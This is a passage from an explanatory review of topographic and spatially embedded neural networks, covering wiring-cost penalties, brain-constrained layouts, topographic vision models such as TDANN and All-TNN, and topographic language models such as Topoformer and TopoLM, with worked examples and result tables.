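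The full penalty produced higher modularity than L1 in both kinds of network. Sheeran and colleagues then used Shannon entropy to measure how evenly each network's total weight was spread over its connections. With four connections, entropy is 2 bits if each has a quarter of the weight, and about 0.85 bits if one has 85% and the others have 5% each. Networks with the full penalty ended training with lower entropy than L1 networks, and the more modular ones had the lowest entropy. L1 networks could also become modular, but their weights stayed more evenly spread.

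Networks with the distance term alone had the lowest entropy of all four groups, so distance seems to cause most of the concentration, and adding communicability weakens it somewhat. This fits the small examples above, where the communication factor penalized exclusive links heavily and favored neurons with more connections. The entropy comparison does not show how much each factor adds to modularity.

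In one example network with the full penalty, a connection's share of the weight correlated with its length at −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. L1 networks showed no relation between the two. The networks with the full penalty put more weight on short connections, as intended, but length explains only a small part of which connections became strong. Self-connections could add to the concentration of weight, since any penalty that includes distance is zero for them. Low entropy is also compatible with a mixed-selective code, because it describes where the weights are, not what the neurons respond to.

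Sheeran and colleagues also studied the eigenvalues of the recurrent weights. Without the activation function, each eigenvalue would give the factor by which a particular pattern of activity grows or shrinks at each time step, and a complex eigenvalue would also rotate the pattern. The full penalty gave a smaller leading eigenvalue than L1 and a wider spread of eigenvalue magnitudes. As the penalty grew, the eigenvalues moved towards the real line.

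Sheeran and colleagues explain this last change by symmetry. The distance between two neurons is the same in both directions, so the weights tend to become symmetric too, and a symmetric weight matrix has only real eigenvalues. The penalty does not force this outcome, because two neurons that connect with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 incur the same penalty as two with weights of 0.5 in both directions, yet the first pair has imaginary eigenvalues. Self-connections, which incur no penalty, offer another possible explanation, because a neuron that connects only to itself contributes a real eigenvalue equal to the weight of that connection.

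### Layouts taken from primate brains

Because a regular box does not reflect the brain's anatomy, later studies placed the neurons according to brain scans. In *Connectome-constrained spatially embedded recurrent neural networks*, Rovný, Akarca and colleagues (2024) gave a network 246 hidden neurons, one for each region in a map of the human brain. They kept the wiring cost but replaced the communicability factor with a separate term. This term penalised the difference between the network's distribution of communicability values and the distribution in one person's brain, which they estimated from a scan of its nerve fibres.

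The networks solved the inference task with 100% accuracy, and their communicability distribution moved towards the target during training. Matching the distribution is a loose requirement, because the term compares sorted lists of values and ignores which pairs of regions they belong to. A network could match the list exactly while giving the highest values to pairs that communicate poorly in the brain. Rovný and colleagues chose this so that training could find different wirings with similar overall properties. They found the resulting weights similar in organisation to the measured ones, but they judged this from images of the two tables.

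*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* brings in human anatomy differently, using 100 regions of the left hemisphere. Its penalty falls as the correlation between the recurrent weights and the closeness of the regions rises, and it also penalizes squared weights. The correlation uses signed weights, so a strong negative weight between distant regions can raise it. The method therefore does not necessarily make long connections weak.

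Sevenster and colleagues included more anatomy in their cortically embedded networks than Sheeran and colleagues did in theirs. They placed the model neurons at the centres of macaque and human cortical areas and measured distances along the folded surface of the cortex. Stimuli entered only through primary sensory areas, and for tasks that ended in an eye movement, the answer came only from the frontal eye fields, so signals had to cross the cortex. In Sheeran and colleagues' networks, every hidden neuron received the inputs and contributed to the outputs, so the task did not require signals to travel any particular distance.

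A second penalty applied when the total absolute weight coming into an area differed from its number of dendritic spines, the small protrusions where neurons receive many of their connections. Sevenster and colleagues had measured counts for 27 macaque regions and inferred the rest. This penalty also limits the rescaling described earlier, which lowers the wiring cost without shortening any connection.

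Many of these networks performed above 95% on sets of up to 26 tasks. The best models had penalties on both long connections and deviations from the spine counts. Their connection strength fell exponentially with distance, as in the macaque and human data, but only when the distance penalty was L2-style (based on squared weights). The L1-style penalty that Achterberg and colleagues proposed did not produce this pattern.

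Unlike an L1-style penalty, a squared penalty pushes a weight toward zero less strongly as the weight shrinks, so it leaves many long connections weak but present. The resulting network looks more like the cortex, but its modules are probably less separable, since weak connections can still carry signals between groups.

### Measured positions of mouse neurons

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues, 2026) used the positions of individual neurons from the MICrONS dataset. The MICrONS programme recorded activity in the visual cortex of a mouse, then reconstructed the same tissue with an electron microscope. The paper's main tests used a recurrent network with one hidden neuron for each of 312 neurons from one part of this dataset.

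The researchers also used the recorded activity to set the starting weights, giving a pair of hidden neurons a stronger initial connection if the corresponding mouse neurons had been active together. Other networks started from random weights. The three tasks were the one-choice inference task, a decision about which of two noisy signals was stronger, and a go/no-go task that required remembering whether to respond. Each accuracy below is the average of 20 runs.

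| Starting weights | Positions | Penalty | Inference | Noisy decision | Go/no-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | L1 | 0.625 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Grid | Distance | 0.628 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Measured | Distance | 0.787 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Grid | Distance and communicability | 0.624 | about 0.50 | about 0.50 |
| Random | Measured | Distance and communicability | 0.628 | 0.812 | 0.939 |
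| From activity | Measured | Distance and communicability | 0.917 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| From activity | Grid | Distance, plus matching to the mouse | 0.963 | 0.862 | 0.927 |
| From activity | Measured | Distance, plus matching to the mouse | 0.985 | 0.880 | 0.951 |

Rovný and colleagues introduced the matching term. Shakiba and colleagues conclude that the starting weights helped most, measured positions gave a further benefit, and communicability had smaller effects that depended on the task.

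The low scores of the other networks make the last two conclusions uncertain. Sheeran and colleagues trained L1 networks to more than 90% accuracy on the inference task, while the L1 networks here reached 62.5% and failed to learn the other two tasks. The most likely reason is the penalty strength, which Shakiba and colleagues fixed at 0.3 for every variant after pilot experiments. They report that moderate changes to this value did not alter the overall pattern. But for 312 neurons with roughly equal weights, multiplying by communicability makes the penalty about 180 times smaller at the start, a much larger change. Network size also matters, since *Paying the price for reach* (2025) found that larger and smaller networks respond differently to strong penalties.

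A lighter penalty could explain why networks with random starting weights and measured positions succeeded on two tasks once the penalty included communicability. It does not explain the inference task, where accuracy was lower with communicability than without it. A lighter penalty could also account for the benefit of measured positions. Shakiba and colleagues rescaled the measured coordinates to run from 0 to 1 along each axis. If the grid points stayed one unit apart, distances on the grid were several times longer, which made the penalty heavier by the same factor. With starting weights from activity and the matching term, switching from the grid to measured positions raised accuracy by only about two percentage points.

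The starting weights had a much larger effect, but two control experiments make it harder to tell why. Permuting the weights left accuracy about the same. Drawing new values from the same distribution reduced accuracy to about chance on the noisy decision and go/no-go tasks, where the networks had scored 0.865 and 0.948. Shakiba and colleagues infer from the first control that the overall statistics matter more than which neuron gets which weight, and from the second that the particular values still carry useful structure. Both could be true if the permutation moved whole neurons together with their weights, which would preserve the pattern of connections and change only its position in space. If so, the network benefits from the pattern but hardly from its position.

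Measured positions with the full penalty gave the highest modularity (Q), between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with about 0.1 for the less constrained networks. The network that combined the matching term with measured positions and starting weights derived from activity did not become as modular. It still had the highest accuracy in the table on all three tasks, so a network could perform well on them without strong modules.

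## Making neighbouring neurons respond alike in vision models

A length penalty groups similar neurons only indirectly, through the connections between them. Some models of the visual cortex instead use a loss that falls when neighbouring neurons respond alike.

Researchers design these models to reproduce well-known maps in the brain. In the primary visual cortex, or V1, many neurons respond best to edges at a particular angle. This preferred orientation changes gradually across the surface, except at pinwheels, points around which every orientation appears in turn. At a later stage of visual processing, in the ventral temporal cortex of humans and the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other images lie together in patches. There are also patches for places, limbs and written words. Face patches tend to lie close to body patches and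 apart from place patches.

### From wiring cost to similar responses

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, reasoned that neurons with similar responses should sit close together to keep wiring short, so they used response similarity as a stand-in for wiring cost. They gave the neurons in one late layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, random positions on a sheet. They fitted a curve to macaque recordings to describe how response similarity falls with distance, and penalised the network during training for departing from it. Face-selective neurons formed clusters much like a macaque face patch.

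This stand-in assumes that neurons with similar responses need to be wired together, which was not always true in Khona and colleagues' networks.

Lee, Margalit and colleagues (2020), in *Topographic deep artificial neural networks reproduce the hallmarks*, developed the approach into a model of the face-processing network. Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, then changed the loss and applied it to almost every layer of a network. They call the result a topographic deep artificial neural network, or TDANN. For each layer, the activation-similarity loss takes four steps to calculate:

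1. Show the network a batch of images and record every neuron's activation for each one.
2. For each pair of neurons in the same neighbourhood of the sheet, calculate the correlation between their responses.
3. Convert the distance d between the two neurons into an inverse distance, 1/(1 + d), which is 1 at distance zero and shrinks as the neurons move apart.
4. Correlate the list of response correlations with the list of inverse distances, and subtract the result from 1.

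The loss is 0 if the two lists agree perfectly and 2 if they are exactly opposed. Training minimises

total loss = task loss + α × (sum of the activation-similarity losses of all layers),

with α = 0.25 in the main model.

Suppose three neurons sit in a row at positions 0, 1 and 2. The table shows each pair's response correlation, and its inverse distance before and after the second and third neurons swap places.

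| Pair | Response correlation | Inverse distance, original order | Inverse distance, after the exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Second and third | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First and third | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

In the original order, the pair with the weakest correlation is also the furthest apart. The two lists correlate at 0.96, so the loss is about 0.04. After the exchange, the pair with the strongest correlation is the furthest apart, the lists correlate at −0.72, and the loss is about 1.72. Some later papers halve the loss so that it runs from 0 to 1, which would give 0.02 and 0.86 here. Halving the loss has the same effect as halving α.

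Like a length penalty, this loss can differ between layouts that have the same task loss. But the neurons' positions stay fixed during training, so gradient descent can lower this loss only by changing weights, which changes what individual neurons compute. In the second layout, it would have to make the first and third neurons respond more alike, and the first and second less alike.

### Why the loss ignores the size of the sheet

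The 2020 version of the loss averaged the absolute differences between response correlations and inverse distances. In the example, this loss is 0.21 for the good layout and 0.32 for the bad one. It causes a problem when the sheet is small. If the three neurons sit at 0, 0.01 and 0.02, their inverse distances are 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, so the absolute loss reaches zero only if all three respond almost identically. The newer loss is still 0.04, because a correlation depends on the pattern of the numbers, not their scale.

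Margalit and colleagues sized each sheet to match a part of the human visual system. They compared neurons within neighbourhoods ranging from 0.047 millimetres across in the earliest layers to 31 millimetres in the last. They report that in layers with short distances, the absolute loss could be minimised only with pathologically high correlations.

Computing the loss only within neighbourhoods also keeps the calculation manageable, because the layer that stands for V1 has 100,352 neurons, which make about five billion pairs. The loss excludes pairs in different neighbourhoods, so it does not directly discourage separate patches for the same category in distant parts of a sheet.

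### Positions that suit copied weights

The TDANN is based on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, which applies each filter, a small set of weights, at every position in the image. Each filter has many copies in a layer, so a change that makes one copy respond more like its neighbours also changes all the others. If neurons were placed arbitrarily on the sheet, gradient descent probably could not make neighbours respond alike everywhere at once.

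Margalit and colleagues therefore chose the positions before the main training. They trained an ordinary ResNet-18 and placed its neurons so that those responding to nearby parts of the image were near one another. Then they picked a neighbourhood at random, swapped random pairs of neurons within it, and undid any swap that raised the activation-similarity loss for a set of striped images. They tried 500 swaps in each neighbourhood and repeated the process 10,000 times. Finally, they froze the positions, reset all the weights to random values and trained the network again.

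Some of the order in the final maps may come from this preparation. Networks trained without the activation-similarity loss had orientation maps with a smoothness of 0.28 to 0.39, compared with 0.03 to 0.04 for networks with random weights and positions. One likely reason is that swapping gathers copies of the same filter, which still share a preferred orientation after the weights are reset. Adding the loss roughly doubled the smoothness, so the preparation cannot explain all of the order in the final maps.

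### Orientation maps and face patches

Margalit and colleagues compared the fourth layer with macaque V1 and the ninth with human ventral temporal cortex. The ranges below are for networks trained from different random seeds, except in the last row, where they are confidence intervals.

| Measure | Real cortex | TDANN | Trained without the loss | Untrained, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
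| Neurons sharply tuned to orientation | 45% | 20–31% | 35–50% | 1–3% |
| Smoothness of the orientation map | 0.68 | 0.64–0.83 | 0.28–0.39 | 0.03–0.04 |
| Pinwheels per square column spacing | about 3.1 | 2.0–2.3 | 0.2–0.8 | 0 |
| Smoothness of the map for stripe width | 0.53 | 0.38–0.54 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Similarity to human responses to five categories | 0.72–0.75 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.65–0.68 | 0.11–0.14 |

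The loss brought both maps and the pinwheels closer to the macaque's, but it left fewer neurons sharply tuned, which made the tuning less like the macaque's. It made little difference to the category responses in the last row, which were already close to the human level with training on the task alone.

In the ninth layer, neurons selective for faces, bodies, characters, places and objects formed patches. The patches did not differ significantly in number or size from those in eight human subjects. The researchers scored the overlap between two kinds of selective neuron from 0 (never in the same place) through 0.5 (no relationship) to 1 (always together). Faces and bodies scored 0.63 to 0.71 in the model and 0.66 to 0.72 in humans. Faces and places scored 0.14 to 0.26 in the model and 0.40 to 0.45 in humans, so the model separated them too strongly. It also had patches for objects, which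 the human data lacked, and a large central place patch with face patches on either side.

The patch counts depend on choices in the analysis. The researchers used a selectivity cut-off of 4 for the human data and 2 for the TDANN, and smoothed only the model's map before counting. They also used these comparisons to help choose α. The evidence is still stronger than if they had fitted α to one result, because the model matched the brain best on several different measures when α was between 0.1 and 0.25. The maps deteriorated at high values of α.

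A later study, *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks*, used images of living and non-living things that varied in how closely they relate to action. TDANNs reproduced the division between animate and inanimate objects in the ventral cortex, but not the layout of the lateral cortex, which is organised by how objects relate to action. Rewarding neighbouring neurons for responding alike therefore does not produce every map in the visual cortex.

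### Accuracy and the choice of task

Margalit and colleagues measured accuracy by freezing each trained network and fitting a simple classifier to its outputs. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories, median accuracy was 43.9% with the activation-similarity loss and 48.5% without it.

Both kinds of network learned without labels, using SimCLR. This method makes two randomly altered versions of each image, for example by cropping it, and trains the network to give similar outputs for versions of the same image and different outputs for different images. When the researchers instead trained the network to name each image's category, the orientation maps were a little worse and the patches disappeared.

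| Training task and spatial loss | Smoothness of the orientation map | Smoothness of the face map | Average number of patches per category |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, newer loss (TDANN) | 0.71 | 0.44 | 1.2 |
| Naming categories, newer loss | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0 |
| SimCLR, absolute loss | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The table shows that the same spatial loss can have very different effects depending on the task. It does not show that training a network to name categories prevents patches from forming, because all three rows use α = 0.25, and the relative weight of the spatial loss at a given α depends on the size and slope of the task loss. Lee and DiCarlo trained their network to classify images and still found face clusters.

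The loss also makes activity across the whole layer more redundant. Margalit and colleagues measured this with effective dimensionality, which estimates how many independent patterns of activity a layer uses. In the ninth layer, the loss lowered the score from 27.8 to 13.2, compared with 16.7 in human ventral temporal cortex. For networks trained to name categories, the score fell from 76.8 to 42.7. This may be one reason for the lost accuracy, because neurons that respond alike give the classifier less information.

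### Estimating the wiring that a map would save

Because the activation-similarity loss contains no connection lengths, Margalit and colleagues tested separately whether their maps would save wiring. For each pair of adjacent layers, they used this procedure:

1. Show the network an image and find its most active neurons in both layers: the top 5% in the layers that model V1 and the top 1% in those that model ventral temporal cortex.
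2. Group the active neurons in the earlier layer into clusters, and start one imaginary fibre at the centre of each.
3. Add fibres until the active neurons are close enough to one on average, within 0.9 millimetres in the V1 layers and 10 millimetres in the later ones.
4. Group the active neurons in the next layer into the same number of clusters, and match the starting points to the new centres so that the total length is as short as possible.

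The two sheets have no natural position relative to each other, so the researchers laid them side by side in four ways and averaged the lengths.

As α rose, estimated fibre length and accuracy in naming objects both fell. At α = 0.25, the TDANN also needed less fibre than the networks trained to name categories or trained with the absolute loss. Margalit and colleagues conclude that low to intermediate values of α balance performance against wiring, and that a purely local rule could shorten the brain's long-range fibres without measuring their length.

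The estimate is very different from the wiring cost used in earlier sections because it does not use the weights. A fibre joins two places because neurons there are active for the same image, whether or not the network has strong connections between them. The length also depends heavily on the number of clusters. If the active neurons form one compact group in each layer, one fibre is enough, but five distant groups need five. A loss that gathers neurons with similar responses will tend to reduce the number of fibres almost by definition. The result supports the idea that clustered activity could need less wiring in a brain, but it does not show that the TDANN's own connections became shorter.

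In a separate simulation, switching on neurons in a face patch produced localised activity in a face patch in the following layer, so the patches pass signals to their counterparts. Testing whether the network needs the patches to recognise faces would require silencing them.

### Giving every location its own weights

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) removes the shared filters. In its all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN, each neuron still receives input from a small part of the layer below but learns its own weights. One neuron can therefore change without altering copies elsewhere, so preparing the positions is unnecessary.

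They also replaced the activation-similarity loss with a weight-smoothness loss. In the preprint of the same paper, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) define it using the cosine distance between two neurons' weight vectors, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the vectors. They average each neuron's distances to the neighbours on its right and below it, then average over the layer. For example, a neuron with weights (1, 0) has a distance of 0 from one with (2, 0), about 0.29 from one with (1, 1), and 1 from one with (0, 1). The loss is therefore lowest when neighbours combine their inputs in the same proportions, regardless of the overall size of the weights.

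Training adjacent neurons to have similar weights seems to be an effective way to make them respond alike. *Weight-similarity Topographic Networks Improve Retinotopy and Noise Robustness* compares networks trained this way with networks trained explicitly for correlated responses. Adjacent neurons' responses were more strongly correlated in the weight-based networks. Only these networks developed smooth maps of position in the visual field, and they did so without any prior arrangement of the neurons.

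Lu and colleagues trained six-layer All-TNNs to sort photographs into 565 categories. They compared these networks with ordinary convolutional networks and with locally connected networks, which are All-TNNs without the smoothness loss. All three had the same number of neurons. The first layer of the All-TNNs developed smooth orientation maps with pinwheels, and the last developed clusters selective for faces, places and tools. The locally connected networks trained on the same images and could also learn different weights at each location, but their neurons with different preferences were scattered among one another. Natural images and a classification task are therefore not enough to produce these maps.

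### What smoothness costs, and its match to human vision

The researchers also tested whether the networks, like people, recognise objects better in some positions than in others. Thirty participants saw objects from 16 categories for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen and then chose the category. The researchers made an accuracy map for each category from these responses and correlated it with each network's map for the same category. The maps could match just because the centre is easy for every category, so the researchers also compared which pairs of categories had similar maps in people and in the networks. The last column shows this second comparison, and α is the strength of the smoothness loss.

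| Network | Classification accuracy | Match to human accuracy maps | Match to human differences between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 43.2% | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | 36.9% | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 0.292 | 0.070 |
| All-TNN, α = 10 | 36.0% | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.8% | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| All-TNN, α = 10, trained with SimCLR | 41.0% | 0.271 | −0.014 |

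Giving up shared filters lowers accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, and adding the smoothness loss at α = 10 lowers it by another 0.9. The SimCLR version was more accurate, but it trained on much more heavily altered images, so the task may not be the reason.

The improvement over the convolutional network in matching the accuracy maps divides similarly, with about two thirds coming from separate weights at each location and the rest from smoothness. Smoothness contributes more to matching the differences between categories. Even the best networks remain far below the limits of 0.869 and 0.667 set by the reliability of the human data. Two versions of the TDANN scored only 0.085 and −0.077 on the accuracy maps, although the self-supervised one reached 0.112 on the differences between categories.

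The last row is evidence against a simple link between maps and behaviour. Lu and colleagues report that the SimCLR-trained networks developed largely the same kinds of maps as those trained on categories, but did not match the human differences between categories. Smooth maps may contribute to this match, but they are evidently not sufficient for it.

### Smooth regions are partly redundant

In All-TNNs, orientation preferences varied widely in the centre of the sheet and were much more uniform towards the edge. When the researchers shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the varied region moved with them. Training apparently keeps neurons diverse where the images contain useful information and reduces the smoothness loss elsewhere by making neurons more alike.

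Lu and colleagues used this pattern to choose which quarter of the neurons to remove, taking them either from the regions with the most varied preferences or from those with the most uniform ones.

| Network | Accuracy before | After silencing varied regions | After silencing uniform regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally connected | 37.0% | 32.1% | 25.7% |
| All-TNN, α = 1 | 34.5% | 21.1% | 30.5% |
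| All-TNN, α = 10 | 35.9% | 10.2% | 29.1% |
| All-TNN, α = 100 | 35.7% | 10.1% | 24.5% |

The map indicates which neurons matter most in All-TNNs, but not in the locally connected networks. But the uniform regions are only partly redundant, since silencing them at α = 10 still reduced the network's accuracy by almost a fifth.

This ablation measures how much different places on the sheet contribute to one overall score, but it doesn't test whether each cluster has its own function. In the preprint, Lu and colleagues suggested using the layout more directly, by silencing particular parts of it, such as the face-selective neurons in the later layers, to model brain damage.

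The smoothness loss also reduced activity. Lu and colleagues estimated energy use by adding the absolute values of every neuron's summed input and activation. By this estimate, All-TNNs used 36% less energy than locally connected networks at α = 10 and 63% less at α = 100. Convolutional networks used about ten times as much as locally connected ones. The estimate does not include connection length, so the savings come from smaller inputs and activations rather than shorter connections.

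### Other ways to obtain a map

Some topographic vision models do without a loss of this kind. *TDSNNs* (Zhou, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes two alternatives from 2024. Qian and colleagues found that local lateral connections, which join nearby neurons in the same layer, were enough to produce topographic organisation. Dehghani and colleagues redesigned the self-organising map, an older method that moves the weights of the most strongly responding neuron towards the input, and those of its neighbours by a smaller amount. Their credit-based version adds learning signals from the top of the network and greatly reduces the usual drop in performance.

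*TDSNNs* applies the activation-similarity loss, in its halved form, to spiking networks. One term compares the neurons' average firing rates, as in the TDANN. A second uses their synchrony instead, measured by how often two neurons fire within a few time steps of each other. Neurons can have the same average rate and still fire at different moments, so the second term measures a closer kind of similarity. The researchers prepared the positions by swapping, much as Margalit and colleagues did, and then trained several kinds of spiking network on ImageNet.

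The networks developed pinwheels in an early layer and clusters of category-selective neurons in the last one. Zhou, Fang and colleagues report that adding the loss did not reduce ImageNet accuracy, compared with a 3% drop for TopoNets, a method for training topographic vision and language models. Each figure compares a topographic network with its own non-topographic version, so the spiking network is not necessarily more accurate than the TopoNets model.

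## Topographic language models trained from scratch

Researchers can use the layout of an image as a starting point for placing neurons in vision models, but text has no comparable layout. Transformers, which most language models use, also move information between layers in a way that complicates spatial layout. Researchers have still trained topographic transformers from scratch, using at least three quite different methods.

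### One vector through every layer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of trainable numbers, for each one. The vectors then pass through alternating attention layers and feedforward blocks.

Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention layer calculates three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query by another token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products to get a score. The higher the score, the more the other token's value counts in a weighted average of all the values. A set of output weights then mixes the entries of that average. Most models run several of these calculations, called heads, in parallel in every attention layer.

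A feedforward block processes each token's vector separately. It is a small network with one hidden layer, usually four times as wide as the vector, and an output layer as wide as the vector.

Neither component replaces the token's vector. Each one adds its output to it:

new vector = old vector + output of the attention layer or feedforward block.

The residual stream is a running total that every layer adds to, so all the layers share the order of its entries. Whatever the first layer adds to the fifth entry stays in that entry through the last layer, unless a later layer cancels it. The queries, keys and hidden feedforward neurons each belong to a single layer, so researchers can place them without affecting any other layer.

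### Local neighbourhoods inside attention

*Topoformer* (Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch, 2025) builds the layout into attention instead of adding a penalty. It arranges the entries of the queries, keys and values on square grids and changes two steps of the attention calculation.

The first change is spatial querying. Normally, each entry of the query multiplies only the matching entry of the key, so with three entries the score is q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + q₃k₃. In a Topoformer, each entry of the key multiplies the sum of all the query entries near it. If the three entries lie in a row, the score becomes

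(q₁ + q₂)k₁ + (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)k₂ + (q₂ + q₃)k₃.

Here q₁ acts through k₁ and k₂, while q₂ acts through all three keys. Neighbouring query entries share many of the same keys, so training tends to change them in similar ways.

The second change, spatial reweighting, lets each output of the attention layer draw only on nearby entries of the averaged values. Like Khona and colleagues' fixed local masks, it rules out long connections. Local connections alone did not produce the full spatial order in early experiments, so the researchers made all the starting output weights positive and ten times larger than usual. Neighbouring outputs share some inputs, so positive weights tend to make them rise and fall together, whereas with mixed signs a shared input can raise one output and lower the other.

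The first test used a network with one attention layer to classify film reviews as positive or negative. An ordinary version was right 83% of the time, a version with spatial querying 81%, and a version with both spatial querying and reweighting 75%. The last version also used smaller neighbourhoods, so reweighting may not account for the whole drop from 81%. Spatial order appeared only where the constraints applied. Spatial querying alone produced maps in the queries and keys, and adding reweighting extended them to the values and outputs.

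Binhuraib and colleagues then trained a 16-layer Topoformer version of BERT, a model that learns to fill in hidden words, on books and Wikipedia for 12 hours. It scored 75.3 on GLUE, a set of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. An ordinary BERT scored 78.1 with several attention heads and 76.9 with one. The Topoformer has a single head, because entries in different heads would have no spatial relation to one another, and this restriction accounts for 1.2 of the 2.8 points lost. The spatial constraints lowered the score most on rating how similar two sentences are, from 82.1 to 75.1.

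To see what the maps represented, the researchers used eight sets of 76 sentences. In the last layer, some regions of the keys responded more strongly to sentences about animate things and others to sentences about inanimate ones. There were similar divisions between concrete and abstract sentences, and between visual and motor ones. The differences in response were much smaller for pairs of sentences with only one word changed, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one.

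Average activity was highly similar for animate and inanimate sentences, and even the strong preferences were small differences on top of this shared pattern. A region that prefers one kind of sentence is therefore also active for the other. Ordinary models have the same overlap. The layout made the preferences easier to see but did not separate the categories, so silencing an "animate" region would probably also affect sentences about inanimate things.

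### A similarity loss on 24 sheets

*TopoLM* (Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues, 2024) left attention fully connected and added the halved form of the activation-similarity loss. Its network resembles GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters. The TopoLM network has 12 attention layers with 16 heads each, and 12 feedforward blocks. Its activation vector has 784 entries, which fit exactly on a 28-by-28 sheet.

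Each attention layer and each feedforward block has its own sheet for its 784 outputs, making 24 sheets in total. The loss is calculated on these outputs before they are added to the residual stream. Because it applies to the combined output of all the attention heads, the model can have several heads, whereas a Topoformer is limited to one.

A full sheet contains 306,936 pairs of neurons, but for each batch of text, training compares only pairs within five randomly chosen neighbourhoods, each up to 11 neurons across. This saves computation and limits the loss to nearby neurons. The loss has a weight of 2.5 on every sheet. Rathi and colleagues found that lower weights produced too little spatial order and higher ones harmed performance.

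### How the model could copy one map

If every sheet put each entry of the vector in the same position, an early layer could add a smooth pattern to the residual stream, and each later layer could keep its own spatial loss low by passing that pattern on. The 24 maps would then be one map repeated 24 times, and we would learn little from their order about how each layer organises its own work.

When Rathi and colleagues trained a version with identical sheets, the same arrangement of noun-selective and verb-selective regions appeared throughout the network.

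To prevent this, they shuffled the positions separately for each sheet. Two entries that are neighbours on one sheet then have about a 1% chance of being neighbours on another, since a neuron has at most 8 neighbours among the 783 others. If a layer copies a smooth pattern entry by entry, the pattern is scattered across the new sheet and the spatial loss is high. A layer could still, in principle, learn output weights that rebuild the earlier map in the new positions.

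The sheets in TopoLM have no spatial relation to one another, which Rathi and colleagues list as a limitation. A brain is continuous tissue, and the effects of stimulating one place can spread, but in TopoLM they would stop at the edge of a sheet. *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026) instead puts all stages of processing on one continuous sheet.

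### What the spatial loss costs

The table compares TopoLM with an otherwise identical network trained without the spatial loss. Both were trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the validation loss, and a perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a uniform choice among 20 tokens.

| Measure | TopoLM | Without the spatial loss |
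|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (lower is better) | 3.075 | 2.966 |
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 21.7 | 19.4 |
| BLiMP, grammatical judgements | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| GLUE, after further training on each task | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Brain-Score, prediction of brain recordings | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The first three rows suggest that the spatial loss causes a modest but real drop in performance, though Rathi and colleagues describe the drop as virtually nil. Perplexity is about 11% higher with the spatial loss. BLiMP tests whether a model can tell which of two sentences is acceptable. Guessing scores 0.5, so the drop from 0.76 to 0.71 removes about a fifth of the model's lead over guessing. Rathi and colleagues suggest that the GLUE score might be higher because the spatial loss, which stayed on during the further training, reduced overfitting. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there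 was only one network of each kind.

### Clusters for language, nouns and verbs

Neuroscientists find the brain's language areas by comparing responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. Rathi and colleagues ran the same comparison on TopoLM, using 160 sentences and 160 strings. They marked every neuron that responded significantly more to sentences, then grew clusters outward from the most selective neurons and discarded any cluster with fewer than ten neurons.

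TopoLM developed several language clusters, and most had similar response patterns, as language areas in the brain do. Unlike the brain, however, TopoLM did not respond more to sentences than to the same kinds of words in random order. The network without the spatial loss did not either, so the discrepancy probably comes from the underlying transformer.

For nouns and verbs, the researchers measured clustering with Moran's I. They gave each neuron a score for how strongly it preferred verbs to nouns, and subtracted the average score of the whole map to get its deviation. Then

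I = (average product of the deviations of neighbouring neurons) ÷ (average squared deviation of all neurons).

In a row of six neurons with scores 1, 1, 1, −1, −1 and −1, four of the five neighbouring pairs have a product of 1 and the middle pair has −1, so I is 0.6. If the scores alternate between 1 and −1, I is −1. A random arrangement gives a value near 0.

A brain scanner mixes the responses of many nearby neurons, so the researchers also blurred the model's activations before calculating preferences.

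| Noun and verb map | Moran's I without blur | Moran's I with blur |
|---|---|---|
| TopoLM | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Same network without the spatial loss | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Topoformer (BERT version) | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Human brain scans | – | 0.96 |

The simulated scanner blur alone raises the ordinary network's score from 0.11 to 0.60, so much of TopoLM's apparent closeness to the brain comes from the blur. The unblurred scores are better evidence that the spatial loss itself creates clusters.

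The Topoformer has the smoothest maps of the three models, yet only about 11% of its neurons had a significant preference for nouns or verbs. A map can therefore vary smoothly without containing clear noun and verb regions. The comparison does not show that TopoLM's method is better in general, because the Topoformer was trained on much less text and its spatial constraints apply only to attention. The noun and verb test also uses phrases of one or two words, which provide little context for attention.

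Another test compared concrete and abstract words. An earlier brain study had found that responses to nouns and verbs differed only for concrete words, such as "rice" and "knit". TopoLM showed a similar contrast, with a Moran's I of 0.80 for concrete words and 0.23 for abstract ones. In a network trained without the spatial loss, the values were 0.11 and 0.12. Since neither network was trained on brain data, this is probably the most specific match between TopoLM's layout and the brain.

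### Comparing weights with a blurred copy

Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025), in *TopoNets*, used a weight-smoothness loss that applies to both vision and language models. It needs neither activations nor pairwise comparisons. For each layer, the calculation has three steps:

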